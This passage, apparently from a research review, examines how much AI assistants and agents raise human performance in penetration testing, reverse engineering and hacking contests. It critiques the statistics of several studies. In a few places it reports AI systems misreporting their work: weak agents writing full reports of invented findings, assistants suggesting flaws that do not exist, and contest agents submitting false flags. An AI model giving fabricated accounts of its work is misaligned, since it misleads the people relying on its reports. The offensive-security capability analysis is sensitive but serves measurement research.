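The 40 participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment all had experience of penetration testing, so they were much more like real attackers than the novices in RAND's trial. But only six had extensive real-world experience, and the pay of about $150 for eight hours was unlikely to attract top testers. Participants were also paid the same whatever they found, unlike criminals, who earn nothing if they fail.

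Criminals can drop a difficult company and try an easier one, so they will succeed more often without AI than someone assigned to a single network. That leaves less room for AI to raise their success rate on each target. AI would then matter more for how many companies they can attack and whether the difficult ones become worth trying. An intelligence service that wants one particular company's files is more like the participants, but it has months instead of hours.

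More time would probably raise H as well. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, according to Lin and colleagues, so an eight- or ten-hour test may end before people make much progress. With two weeks, more of the unassisted participants would have reached the internal networks, and some of the 50-point uplift would have shown up as time saved instead.

Private tools could increase or reduce how much AI helps attackers. A group that already has software for moving through networks gains little from an agent that does the same job. But if the agent can operate that software, or adapt it to a new target in minutes, the group may gain more than someone with a standard toolkit. Neither study could test this, because each gave all its participants the same standard attack machine.

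The comparison group may also have been slower than testers were before AI tools existed, because those who now use AI in much of their work had to do without it for a day. If so, part of the measured uplift comes from that slowdown, which past attackers didn't face. But the test may understate the uplift in another way, because people with AI had to use one model and one harness, while an attacker can pick the best available and spend months learning to use them.

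The experiment is good evidence that agents help working penetration testers who have a day to attack an unfamiliar network. The result probably carries over to criminals of similar skill, though the size of the gain could be quite different. The experiment offers little evidence about the best-equipped groups, because it included only three pairs of very experienced people and there are no separate results for them. A useful test for those groups would give established red teams several weeks to attack a network that defenders are watching, using their own tools and models.

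## Reverse engineers with AI, without AI, and agents on the same programs

Attackers reverse-engineer commercial software to find flaws without the source code, and defenders reverse-engineer malware to learn what it does. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), which tests agents on this kind of work, reports that the main catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited lists 1,635, and that 46.5% of them come from vendors that keep their source code private.

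Yu and colleagues ran their penetration-testing agent alone only once. Reverse engineering allows a fuller comparison because researchers have scored people alone, people with AI, and agents alone on the same two programs, using the same list of seven things to understand. With models of the GPT-4o generation, less experienced people earned points almost twice as fast, while experts showed no measurable gain. Three models from 2026, working alone, later matched the ten most efficient people. But nobody has tested experts with the newer models on these programs.

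### Novices and experts with GPT-4o-era assistants

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) began *Decompiling the Synergy* with a survey of 153 reverse engineers who had used language models in their work. About 68% found the models occasionally beneficial, 25% highly advantageous and 7% unhelpful. The most common use was summarising functions, the blocks of code that make up a program. The researchers built this and five other common uses into IDA Pro, a standard reverse engineering tool, and added a chat window.

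They then recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 self-described novices from the respondents. The experts averaged six years of experience and the novices two, so the novices were not beginners. Each person studied two programs, one with AI and one without. One program, called RPC, imitates a server that takes commands from other computers, and the other, Secrets, imitates an encrypted file manager. Each has 26 functions and fewer than 500 lines of code.

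The study randomized which program participants analyzed with AI and which they analyzed first, so gains from practice could not be mistaken for gains from AI, whereas in Meta's study they could be. Participants could read the code but not run it, and had to explain in writing how someone could access a protected file. Graders gave one point for each of seven facts about the program and an eighth point for a fully correct solution.

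The main measure was the understanding rate, the score divided by minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.07 points per minute with AI and 0.04 without it, a 98% increase based on the unrounded averages (p = 0.03). Experts did slightly better with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A higher rate may not mean better understanding. Someone who gives up after 15 minutes with two points earns 0.13 points per minute, while someone who earns all eight in 80 minutes has a rate of 0.10. Over all sessions, with and without AI, experts averaged 4.8 points and novices 3.1, in about the same time. Basque and colleagues don't give novices' scores with and without AI separately, so we can't tell whether novices with AI understood as much as experts or only earned points as quickly.

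### How far AI levelled skills

Basque and colleagues conclude that AI made novices as fast as experts, because they found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups were equal. With 24 people in each group, the comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, conventionally a large effect. For the same reason, the experts may have gained a fair amount from AI without the study detecting it.

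AI raised the novices' average a lot, but it helped some much more than others and left many far behind the experts. Five of the ten people who scored the most points per minute with AI were novices, but so were nine of the ten who scored the fewest. Those bottom ten averaged 0.02 points per minute, half the average for novices without AI.

Even so, this is stronger evidence of skill-levelling than RAND's trial produced. One likely reason is that participants rarely wrote their own prompts. They could right-click on a function and choose a feature such as "summarise", and the tool sent the code to the model with a prompt the researchers had written. Only 75 of the 1,517 requests went through the chat window. Participants therefore had little chance to leave out necessary information, which was the main problem in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues.

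The scoring may also have favoured AI. Five of the 14 specific points, three for RPC and two for Secrets, were for naming a standard algorithm, such as a common method of encryption. Models are good at recognising these algorithms because they are widely described online. For functions that implemented known algorithms, 85% of the names models suggested were right, compared with 66% of the names people chose. For other functions, models were right 57% of the time and people 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. An attacker looking for a new flaw in a company's own code would probably gain less from AI than the headline figure suggests.

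### Time saved and time lost

Experts showed no clear overall gain from AI, but it greatly changed how long they spent on some functions. With AI, they were roughly two and a half times as fast on four functions, all of which implemented standard algorithms. They took more than three times as long on two functions with custom code.

The experts may have spent some of that extra time studying the unusual parts of a program more closely, since they no longer had to puzzle out things like compression routines. They may also have lost time to AI explanations of the custom code that were confusing or wrong. The timings fit both possibilities, and the extra time didn't noticeably raise the experts' understanding rate.

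The clearest harm came from asking the AI to find vulnerabilities. Three people reported a nonexistent flaw in RPC after the AI suggested it. Each spent at least 231% more time than average on the function where the flaw was supposed to be. Participants spent about two and a half minutes on a typical function, so the false lead would have taken about six extra minutes on a function like that, in a session of a little over an hour.

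EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, says in its summary that AI gave false leads in about 20% of sessions. The paper reports misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 write-ups, but ten of those write-ups came from people working without AI. It attributes only the three invented flaws to the AI's suggestions, which is about 6% of the 48 sessions with AI.

People who used the vulnerability feature more also tended to score lower. The feature may have misled them, or people who were already stuck may have been more likely to try it. Participants made only 34 requests to the feature in the whole study.

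False leads could waste much more or much less time in real work than in this study. Participants couldn't run the program, which is often a quick way to find out that a suspected flaw isn't real. But someone without a time limit might spend days trying to exploit a flaw that doesn't exist. Agents that test suspected flaws before reporting them should waste less of an expert's time than the assistants in this study did.

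Of the ten AI users with the highest success rates, nine made all their requests about a function on their first visit to it. Two other users did the same. Early questions may be more useful, but someone who understands a function straight away also has no reason to ask again later.

Basque and colleagues also counted the names, comments and other labels that people and AI added to the code. People who added more labels by hand tended to understand the program better, but the number the AI added had no such relationship with understanding. Naming a function may help a person understand it, in which case an assistant that does all the naming removes some useful work. Or people who understand a program may find more to label.

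Trials in ordinary programming suggest that experts' gains from AI can change quickly. According to METR (2026), experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when using the AI tools of early 2025 (confidence interval 2% to 39%). With the tools available later that year, developers from the same trial took an estimated 18% less time (38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers the later figures unreliable and says they probably understate the speedup from AI, because many developers refused to take part, or held back tasks, rather than work without AI.

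### Agents on the same two programs

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as agents on RPC and Secrets. Each model attempted each program five times. The agents used IDA Pro to read the code and, like the people, could not run the programs. An AI grader scored their reports on the seven specific points, leaving out the eighth. It agreed with the consensus of three human annotators on 94.5% of the 200 decisions checked.

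For comparison, Doria and colleagues ranked the 48 people by understanding rate on each program and divided them into the top ten, the middle 28 and the bottom ten.

| Average score out of 7 | RPC | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
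| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Turbo | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The three best models did about as well as the top ten people, and the other models were far behind. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so attackers could use it without safeguards, although running it requires expensive hardware.

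These human scores include people who had AI. The three groups add up to 48 on each program, so they include every participant, and about half of the participants had AI on any given program. Doria and colleagues describe the people whose working methods they analysed as unassisted, but they don't say this about the people in the score comparison. If AI helped some people into the top ten, the agents had to match a higher standard than unaided people would have set.

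The top ten earned points fastest, but they did not necessarily understand the most. A slow, thorough expert who earned all seven points could be in the middle group.

### Testing whether an agent is as good as a person

Doria and colleagues used a non-inferiority test because a non-significant difference would not show that an agent is as good as a person. The test assumes that the agent is worse by at least some margin, and the agent passes only if the data rule that out.

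They set the margin at one point. Let D be the agent's average score minus the top ten's average. The starting assumption is that D ≤ −1. To test it, one calculates a lower limit for D, below which the true difference is unlikely to lie:

D − t × √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )

s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the agent's and the people's scores, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs and people, and t depends on the sample sizes and the chosen confidence level. The agent passes if the limit is above −1.

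On RPC, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 6.6 over five runs and the ten people averaged 6.7, both with standard deviations of 0.5. So D is −0.1, the square root is 0.27, and t is about 1.86 for 95% confidence. That gives a lower limit of about −0.6, so the model passes. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 all passed on both programs, even after the researchers corrected for running 18 tests. The three models they classed as frontier (GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) failed as a group on RPC, with a lower limit of −2.21, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did so badly.

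One point is a reasonable margin on a seven-point scale, since even strong human analysts often miss one. But some points matter more to an attacker than others, so an agent could pass while missing the flaw that makes an attack possible, as long as it found nearly everything else. The scale is also too short to measure how much better than people a model might be, because the top ten already scored close to full marks on RPC.

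The five runs show how consistently a model handles one program, but they reveal little about how it would do on another. The results therefore support conclusions about RPC and Secrets, not about reverse engineering in general.

The difference in speed is much larger than any difference in score. On RPC, the three best models took 10.5 minutes on average and the strong human group took 75, so the models were 7.2 times as fast. On Secrets, the times were 11.1 and 46.6 minutes, so the models were 4.2 times as fast. The strong group's time on RPC is surprising, because the average participant took only about 68 minutes and one would expect the strong group to be faster. The models were still more than six times as fast as the average participant.

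### When a low score comes from the harness

Some of the weaker models scored much higher for understanding RPC when they didn't have to look for the code. Gemma 4 31B, which can run on a single graphics processor, scored 3.2 when it had to request code through IDA Pro. When Doria and colleagues put IDA Pro's reconstruction of the whole program in the model's prompt, it scored 6.8 and passed the test against the top ten people. With a reconstruction from another tool, it scored a perfect 7.0 in all five runs.

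Someone with a few weeks' training could export that code and paste it into a prompt. Gemma's low score as an agent on RPC would therefore have been a poor guide to how much it could help a person who knew to do this. The researchers found no similar improvement in a weak model on Secrets, and the three frontier models did not improve significantly as a group.

Weak models also sometimes hardly looked at the program. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the agent made at most two useful requests to IDA Pro and then wrote a full report of invented findings. An expert would probably notice that such a report matched nothing in the code, but a novice might believe it.

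### Larger and better protected programs

RPC and Secrets are much smaller than most commercial software. Some of the models may also have been trained on the programs' source code, which was public before those models' training ended. Doria and colleagues could not rule out that this helped.

Vals AI avoided both problems by commissioning 19 new programs that average almost 17,000 lines, nearly 40 times the length of RPC or Secrets. It compiled them into 262 versions, many with protection that scrambles the code or detects attempts to study it. An agent fully solves a version by completing all six of its tasks. Unlike the people and agents in the earlier studies, these agents could run the programs.

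| Type of program | GPT-5.6 Sol: average tasks completed (of 6) | GPT-5.6 Sol: fully solved | GPT-5.5: fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 5.00 | 83% | 33% |
| Network protocols | 4.42 | 66% | 11% |
| File formats | 4.16 | 44% | 0% |
| Games | 3.52 | 0% | 0% |
| Malware | 2.06 | 8% | 2% |

The firmware figures are based on only six versions. GPT-5.5 rarely solved these tasks completely, though a related model, GPT-5.5 Pro, matched the top ten people on the small programs. Vals AI tested no people, so the results don't show whether experts are still better at this kind of work. Reverse engineers might fail on the same heavily protected malware, at least in the time a study could pay for. GPT-5.6 Sol is no longer the strongest model.

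### What experts might gain from newer agents

The experts' results with older AI assistants are a poor guide to what they would gain from the new agents. The experts who showed no gain used GPT-4o and similar models, which could summarise or name a function when asked. The agents that matched the best people were much newer models that decided for themselves what to read. The two studies together therefore don't support the conclusion that AI doesn't help experts because agents can already do the work alone.

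The scores give an idea of what people could gain by delegating to an agent. On average, a person from the middle group who handed in the report of one of the three best agents would score about 2.5 points more on RPC and nearly three points more on Secrets. The top ten would gain about zero points on RPC and a little over half a point on Secrets, and their main benefit would be saved time. How much time they would save depends on how long they would need to check the agent's report, which neither study measured.

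An expert might gain more by working with the agent, because people and agents read programs very differently. In a typical session on RPC, 82% of the strong agents' moves between functions were jumps to a distant, unconnected part of the program, compared with 7% for the top human participants. People mostly followed the connections between functions and kept returning to functions they had already seen. These repeat visits made up 86% of people's views and 8% of agents' views. Both groups eventually looked at about the same share of the program. Doria and colleagues call the agents' approach "greedy fetching".

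Greedy fetching suits small programs, because the agent can keep everything it has read in its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. The researchers checked whether the full reconstructed code of 4,000 real programs would fit in a window of a million tokens. It was too long for 1.9% of the Linux system programs and 39.1% of the Windows applications. When a program doesn't fit, the agent has to choose what to read and what to keep. An expert who has studied similar software may be able to tell it where to look, which is mostly how people helped the agent in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

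But different reading habits don't necessarily lead to different mistakes. The researchers could check this with data they already have, by pairing each person's write-up with an agent's and counting the points that at least one of them found. On Secrets, the top ten people averaged 5.5 out of seven points and GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.0. A pair would find about 6.8 points if their misses were independent, but only 6.0 if the person missed everything the agent missed. On RPC, a pair could score barely higher than the agent alone.

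A proper test would need harder programs. The games in Vals AI's benchmark look suitable, because GPT-5.6 Sol completed more than half of the tasks on average but never all six. An expert who could supply the missing part would add a lot. Researchers could randomly assign experts to three conditions and run the agent alone as a fourth:

- an expert with ordinary tools and no AI
- an expert who directs an agent throughout
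- an expert who works separately from the agent, then sees its report and combines the two
- an agent alone, with as much running time as the agents in the other conditions

If experts who direct the agent did better than those who only see its report at the end, directing it must help more than getting a second opinion from it. Graders should record which tasks each expert and agent completed, so that researchers can see whether they fail on the same ones. They should also record how long people spend on false leads.

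Such a trial would be expensive because it would need many experts. If their scores varied as much as the 48 participants' scores did on RPC, reliably detecting a gain of one point in seven would take about 54 experts in each condition, more than twice as many as Basque and colleagues recruited. Experts' scores probably vary less than a mixed group's, which would lower that number, and giving each expert several programs would lower it further. Recruitment could be harder than it was in 2024, since the experts who rely most on agents may refuse to work without them, as METR's developers did.

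## Human teams, AI-assisted teams and agents in hacking competitions

Hacking competitions are a cheap source of data on people, agents and combinations of the two, because hundreds of hackers attack the same challenges and researchers don't have to recruit or pay them. But entrants usually choose whether to use AI. A gap in results between those who use it and those who don't may come from the AI or from differences between the people, which random assignment would have evened out.

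### A university contest with a chat assistant

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* describes a 24-hour contest on a university campus. Its 17 challenges were new, so no model could have learned the solutions from the internet. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF.

Participants used a chat assistant with a choice of three Claude models. The assistant could search a library of documents, but participants ran the commands and submitted the flags themselves. The assistant recorded 2,299 messages from 38 people. No group worked without AI, so the study provides evidence about AI-assisted teams and agents but not about human teams working alone.

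Before the contest, about 60% of participants expected to refine solutions together with the AI, and a similar share expected to ask it to confirm their own ideas. In practice, they most often delegated, usually by pasting in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Delegation had a prevalence of 38% in the logs, compared with an average of 16% across joint refinement, requests for confirmation and rejected suggestions.

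Participants let the AI decide what to do and carried out its instructions. They usually ran a suggested command at once and pasted the output back, with a median of 23 seconds between the suggestion and the reply, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands. An agent with its own terminal does this faster and without copying mistakes.

High-scoring teams tended to give the AI whole challenges early, which would collect the easy points, and then broke the remaining challenges into smaller tasks. Lower-scoring teams started with specific questions and later asked vague ones, such as what to try next.

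Some of the weakest teams repeatedly pasted in the same challenge without adding anything. These teams repeated 23% of their requests to solve a whole challenge. The study reports that 13% of the repeats succeeded, about half the 27% success rate of novice AI users overall. However, its appendix defines the 13% as the share of repeats that failed, so the exact figure is doubtful. The difficulty of the challenges would also explain some of the gap, because people repeat a request only after it has failed, and requests fail more often on hard challenges.

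These teams retried in the same conversation, where the model could still read its earlier wrong answer, so their attempts were far from independent. Independent retries can help, since an agent with a 30% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in three such attempts about 66% of the time.

### Skill with AI and skill at hacking

Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks they gave the assistant, compared with 27% for those with little or none. A task could be anything from a single command to a whole challenge, so these rates are not the share of challenges solved. They also exclude tasks with an unknown outcome, about a third of all tasks that ended.

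The more experienced users wrote better requests and used recognised prompting techniques, such as working through a problem in steps, about three times as often. Novice AI users received 91% of the refusals, including one who asked for a target's social security number.

AI experience seems to have made up for some missing hacking knowledge. Of the people with little hacking knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% reached intermediate or high scores and 91% solved more than one challenge. Of those with little of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. Only three people had at least intermediate hacking knowledge but little AI experience, and two of them solved at most one challenge.

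These groups are small, and the percentages for the first one are consistent with a group of just 11 people. A more basic problem is that the study measured AI experience by asking people how many security challenges they had already solved with AI. Anyone who had solved more than five had also practised on hacking challenges, even if the AI did much of the work, so the study does not cleanly separate skill with AI from skill at hacking. Testing how well people use AI on problems outside security would separate the two better.

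The highest scorers generally had both skills. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and found that strong players told the model things it could not know, such as which outputs looked odd and what they suspected. One team that did this on a difficult hardware challenge completed the whole first part, getting further than any of the three agents whose logs the reviewer read. A weaker team that added little to the challenge description got about as far as those agents.

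One participant with no hacking experience solved several challenges by repeatedly asking the assistant to explain things and using the answers to set it new tasks. This person finished second among the beginners, but said afterwards that the greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

### Whether the people were the bottleneck

The researchers also ran four agent harnesses with each of the three models. The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each combination solved.

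| Harness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost less than $100 in model fees. Participants could also choose its model, Sonnet 4.5, in their chat assistant. The study therefore concludes that people's prompts and the context they left out often limited results more than the model's reasoning did.

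The comparison doesn't quite establish that people were the bottleneck, because the agent also had better tools. It could install software and run commands directly, while participants had a chat window, which could have been as much of a bottleneck as the people using it. Even with no person involved, Sonnet 4.5 solved 12 challenges in one harness and only 3 in another. The agents also had up to three attempts per challenge, and the best of 12 combinations will look better than a typical one.

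The gap between 62% and 27% is better evidence for a human bottleneck, because everyone in that comparison used the same assistant. But the gap could also reflect other differences between the groups, such as hacking knowledge. Organisers could test how much the chat window mattered by giving some teams the best agent to direct. The study came closest to this when the agent's developers guided it through its failures. Their guidance raised its score to 5,700, which would have won the contest, but they knew their agent far better than an ordinary team would.

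### NeuroGrid

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises, held a much larger 72-hour contest, NeuroGrid, in November 2025. Human-only teams and AI teams worked on the same 36 challenges in separate events. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* covers the 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams that attempted at least one challenge.

| | AI teams | Human-only teams |
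|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one challenge | 87 of 120 (73%) | 441 of 958 (46%) |
| Solve rate among teams with a solve | 27% | 16% |
| Solve rate on very easy challenges | 42.6% | 19.1% |
| Solve rate on easy challenges | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| Best team | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

The company reports that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human-only teams, but its other figures imply a ratio of about 2.7. They show that 73% of AI teams solved at least one challenge and that those teams solved 27% of the challenges on average, so the average across all AI teams was about 20%. The same calculation gives about 7% for human-only teams. The 2.7 ratio is based on the unrounded rates.

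The headline figure is higher because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that almost nobody solves. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge 50% of the time and another 4% of the time, while human teams solve them 25% and 0.5% of the time. The two ratios are 2 and 8, so their average is 5. But the AI teams' average solve rate is 27% and the human teams' is about 13%, a ratio of 2.1.

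By Hack The Box's method, the ratio was 2.40 on very easy challenges, 3.89 on medium ones and 2.97 on hard ones. The company concludes that AI helps most with work of medium difficulty, but that conclusion depends on measuring the advantage as a ratio. The AI teams' lead in percentage points was larger on very easy challenges (23.5 points) than on easy ones (14.2), although the ratio was smaller.

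The ratio also fell among better teams, from 3.2 for the whole field to 2.84 for the top 25%, 2.3 for the top 10% and 1.69 for the top 5%. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. If the best human teams solve 60%, the ratio can't exceed 1.67. The ratio for the top 5% is imprecise, because the top 5% of the AI field is only six teams.

The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, including three that no AI team solved. This shows the AI teams of November 2025 had gaps in their abilities. It is weaker evidence that the best people were generally better than the best AI teams, because there were eight times as many human-only teams, and a larger field is more likely to include an exceptional team.

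Hack The Box sells training for security staff and AI agents, and its report advises security chiefs to invest in training and in keeping their best people. The company can easily count solves correctly, but it has an interest in showing that AI makes a large difference and that people need training to benefit from it. It also describes its figures loosely. Its press release describes the 16% solve rate as that of "top" human-only teams, while its report describes it as that of teams that had completed a challenge.

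### What an "AI team" was

People supervised NeuroGrid's AI teams to varying degrees. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes this supervision for the team that finished fifth. 0ca solved no challenge by hand, but launched the runs, chose the models and encouraged agents to try something new when they gave up. A free model solved eight challenges, and stronger models in the same harness solved ten more. 0ca then solved another five by working more interactively with a programming assistant, and another seven by switching to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

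*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports on the winning agent, CAI, which captured 41 of the contest's 45 flags. The paper calls CAI autonomous but also describes people operating it remotely.

The AI teams' results don't measure A, because people chose the models and restarted agents that had stopped. They don't measure T cleanly either, because nobody sorted the AI teams by their members' hacking skill or recorded how much each person contributed. A team could be an expert guiding an agent closely or a beginner who left one running unattended. The number of people on a team also varied. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve reports entering the human-only event alone and finishing in the top four.

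0ca's approach required persistence and knowledge of AI products more than knowledge of hacking. It also cost money, and someone with less hacking skill but a larger budget might have placed higher. 0ca started cautiously to save on fees and tried Codex only on the last day, when it solved four challenges, two of them hard. For next time, 0ca recommends running several agents on every challenge from the start.

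### Who chooses to use AI

Self-selection could produce a gap as large as NeuroGrid's even if AI had no effect. Suppose skilled teams solve 30% of the challenges and casual teams solve 4%, with or without AI. If 15% of the human-only teams and 60% of the AI teams are skilled, the human-only teams will solve about 8% of the challenges on average and the AI teams about 20%, a ratio of about 2.5.

The human-only field probably contained more casual entrants. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved nothing. Entering the AI event also took some technical skill, because people had to connect an agent to the contest's software. But some of the best hackers may have preferred to compete against other people, and some AI entrants may have been software developers who could have solved very little on their own. In that case, the true uplift for AI entrants would be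 larger than the gap.

Agents solved many of these challenges with little or no guidance, so AI does help with them, but the comparison can't show how much.

A smaller competition in 2025 illustrates the problem. Teams had ten days for 16 challenges and chose how to work with AI (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026, *AI In Cybersecurity Education*).

| Way of working | Teams | Average solved | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
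| People using a chatbot | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
| Agent alone | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Both | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

Teams that combined people and agents did best. This may be because people and agents have complementary skills, but teams able to build an agent were probably stronger to begin with, and the organisers offered bonus credit for autonomous approaches. The best team with a chatbot solved eight challenges, only one fewer than the best combined teams. The table leaves out 16 teams that took part but had no valid solves. If most of them used a chatbot, the true average for chatbot teams was even lower than the table shows.

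In Hack The Box's 2026 contest for business teams, strong teams were much more likely to bring agents. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* counts 54 teams with a registered agent account, including 17 of the top 25. Only 21 of the 54 finished outside the top 100. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* concludes that the teams that brought agents were the ones that least needed help. A simple comparison of teams with and without agents would therefore make agents look very effective even if they had contributed nothing. Hack The Box acknowledges that the pattern doesn't prove agents caused the better results.

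Organisers could avoid much of this problem by having the same people work both with and without an agent. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, a contest held in late 2025 to measure uplift, was designed to have competitors work alone in some scenarios and guide an agent in others. Each competitor can then supply evidence about both H and T. As in Meta's study, unless the scenarios are equally hard, organisers have to vary which ones each competitor does alone and which with an agent.

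### Whether weaker teams gained

The headline mentioned earlier, that agentic AI "hinders rookies", is about the NeuroGrid competition and refers to speed. SecurityBrief UK, which ran the article under the same headline, reports that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, but that AI sometimes helped weaker teams solve more challenges. The headline is therefore mostly compatible with trials in other settings, which found that less skilled people gain the most.

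The solve counts support the second point. About 27% of AI teams solved nothing, compared with 54% of human-only teams. A team 40% of the way up the AI rankings therefore had at least one solve, while a team at the same position in the human-only rankings had none. The two groups were equal only at the very bottom, where both had zero solves.

The speed result is also compatible with a benefit from AI. Like the speed figures in RAND's trial, it covers only those who finished, and AI may have helped some finish slowly who would otherwise not have finished at all. The speed figures also conflict. Hack The Box's report describes AI teams as 43% faster across all solving teams, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes them as marginally slower on average. Both could be right if one figure is based on medians and the other on means.

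"Rookies" is also the wrong word for the low-ranked teams, because Hack The Box sorted teams by results, not experience. It then described the low-ranked ones as early-career staff. A low-ranked AI team might be an experienced hacker with a cheap model or an agent that crashed on the first day. Sorting AI teams by results also puts the teams for which AI worked worst in the bottom group.

Being able to rescue a stuck agent probably still makes a real difference. Hack The Box reports that weaker AI teams often got caught in unproductive loops. This skill matters most when the agent is nearly good enough to finish alone. A novice can delegate to an agent that completes challenges by itself, but when an agent stalls halfway, it is more useful to someone who notices and knows what to try instead. The agents of November 2025 stalled on many of NeuroGrid's challenges, whereas those in the retest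 by Sperisen and colleagues finished everything. So a contest may favour skilled operators while agents are weak, then favour novices a year later when agents have improved.

### One beginner in a national contest

The case study by Schachner and Wachter shows how someone can solve more challenges with an agent and still be slow. An undergraduate with no CTF experience used an early version of CAI, the framework that later won NeuroGrid, on five challenges from Austria's national contest. The student had worked in IT for about six years, so would count as a technical user here. For comparison, Schachner and Wachter surveyed 29 people who had tried the challenges the previous year.

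| Challenge | Student's result | Student's hours (attempts) | Survey average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation, beginner | Solved | 7 (19) | 1.8 (4.4) |
| Web, easy | Solved | 1 (5) | 0.8 (1.7) |
| Miscellaneous, easy | Solved | 1 (5) | 2.3 (2.7) |
| Cryptography, medium | Not solved | 10 (20) | 3.3 (2.3) |
| Reverse engineering, hard | Solved | 4 (10) | 7.7 (5.0) |

The student solved four of the five, including the one rated hardest, but needed more attempts than average on each, though the attempts were fairly quick. On the beginner's exploitation challenge, the framework could not use a debugging tool properly, so the student had to do a calculation by hand. The student did not solve the cryptography challenge after 20 attempts in ten hours. One expert in the survey had solved it in an hour on the first attempt.

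These results don't measure uplift, because nobody knows how many challenges the student would have solved without the agent. The student had also practised with it on other challenges first. The comparison group is weak because only four to 18 people answered the questions about each challenge, they reported their own times, and more than two thirds of the 29 respondents used AI in their security work. The models, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, were much weaker than those of 2026.

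The student said that the main obstacle before the study was not knowing where to start, and that the agent helped by suggesting approaches, putting the steps in order and naming suitable tools. This resembles the onboarding uplift in RAND's trial, but here the student got enough help to finish most of the challenges. The student also reported being able to do beginner-level tasks alone afterwards, a benefit that a contest score doesn't measure.

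### Contests in 2026

In 2025, agents often started contests fast and then stalled. Anthropic reports that Claude was in fourth place after solving 13 of 30 challenges within an hour in an invitation-only contest for technology companies in June. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' agent led an industrial-systems contest after seven hours but finished sixth, partly because the researchers switched it off halfway through.

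*Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of picoCTF, Carnegie Mellon University's hacking contest for students and independent learners. In 2026, each of the top 50 teams solved every challenge, so only speed separated them. In 2025, the gap between first and fiftieth place had been 1,500 points.

| picoCTF | Earlier years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard challenges solved, whole field | 5–7% | Over 18% |
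| Median time to the first solve of a hard challenge | 40–340 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Active first-time entrants who solved a hard challenge | 20–26% in most years to 2024 | Nearly half |

Comparing years avoids one form of self-selection, because the figures cover everyone who entered, whether or not they used AI. But other changes between years could also affect the results. Kearns and colleagues consider easier challenges, leaked answers and a stronger field, and find that AI explains the results better than any of these. Their case is persuasive because entrants solved new challenges within minutes of the start, before leaks could plausibly have spread. However, the researchers had no direct record of who used AI, and they relied on their own judgment that the challenges were as hard as before.

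The same data offer some support for the idea that AI helps beginners catch up. Before AI tools were widely available, 84% of people who competed more than once improved their position relative to other competitors. After 2023, only 41% did. Kearns and colleagues raise the possibility that relying on AI had stopped people from learning. A simpler explanation is that newcomers had become much stronger, so returning competitors could improve and still rank lower than before.

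Some picoCTF entrants ran agents that found false flags on the internet and submitted them without anyone checking. After the organisers disqualified them, several of these entrants protested that they hadn't meant to cheat. An entrant loses points for this mistake, but an attacker whose agent behaved this way could waste days on a false lead or alert the target.

Organisers have begun to adapt their rules to AI. One Hack The Box event allows people to use AI for ideas and scripts but puts fully and partly autonomous solves outside its scope, and the company reviews teams whose timing doesn't look human. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose company develops CAI, want contests to switch to a format where teams attack each other's systems while defending their own. This would test agents against opponents who react, which most CTFs and cyber ranges don't do.

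The human baseline, H, is getting harder to measure, which complicates research on uplift. Organizers of online contests can ban AI, but they can't see what competitors have open on another screen. Secret use would raise the apparent baseline and make uplift look smaller. Kearns and colleagues suggest moving serious comparison to classrooms, clubs and local events, where people can watch one another work. Researchers could use such events to compare people with and without agents under supervision, although the events would attract fewer of the elite hackers who make large online contests valuable.

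## What reports of real attacks show about the human's part

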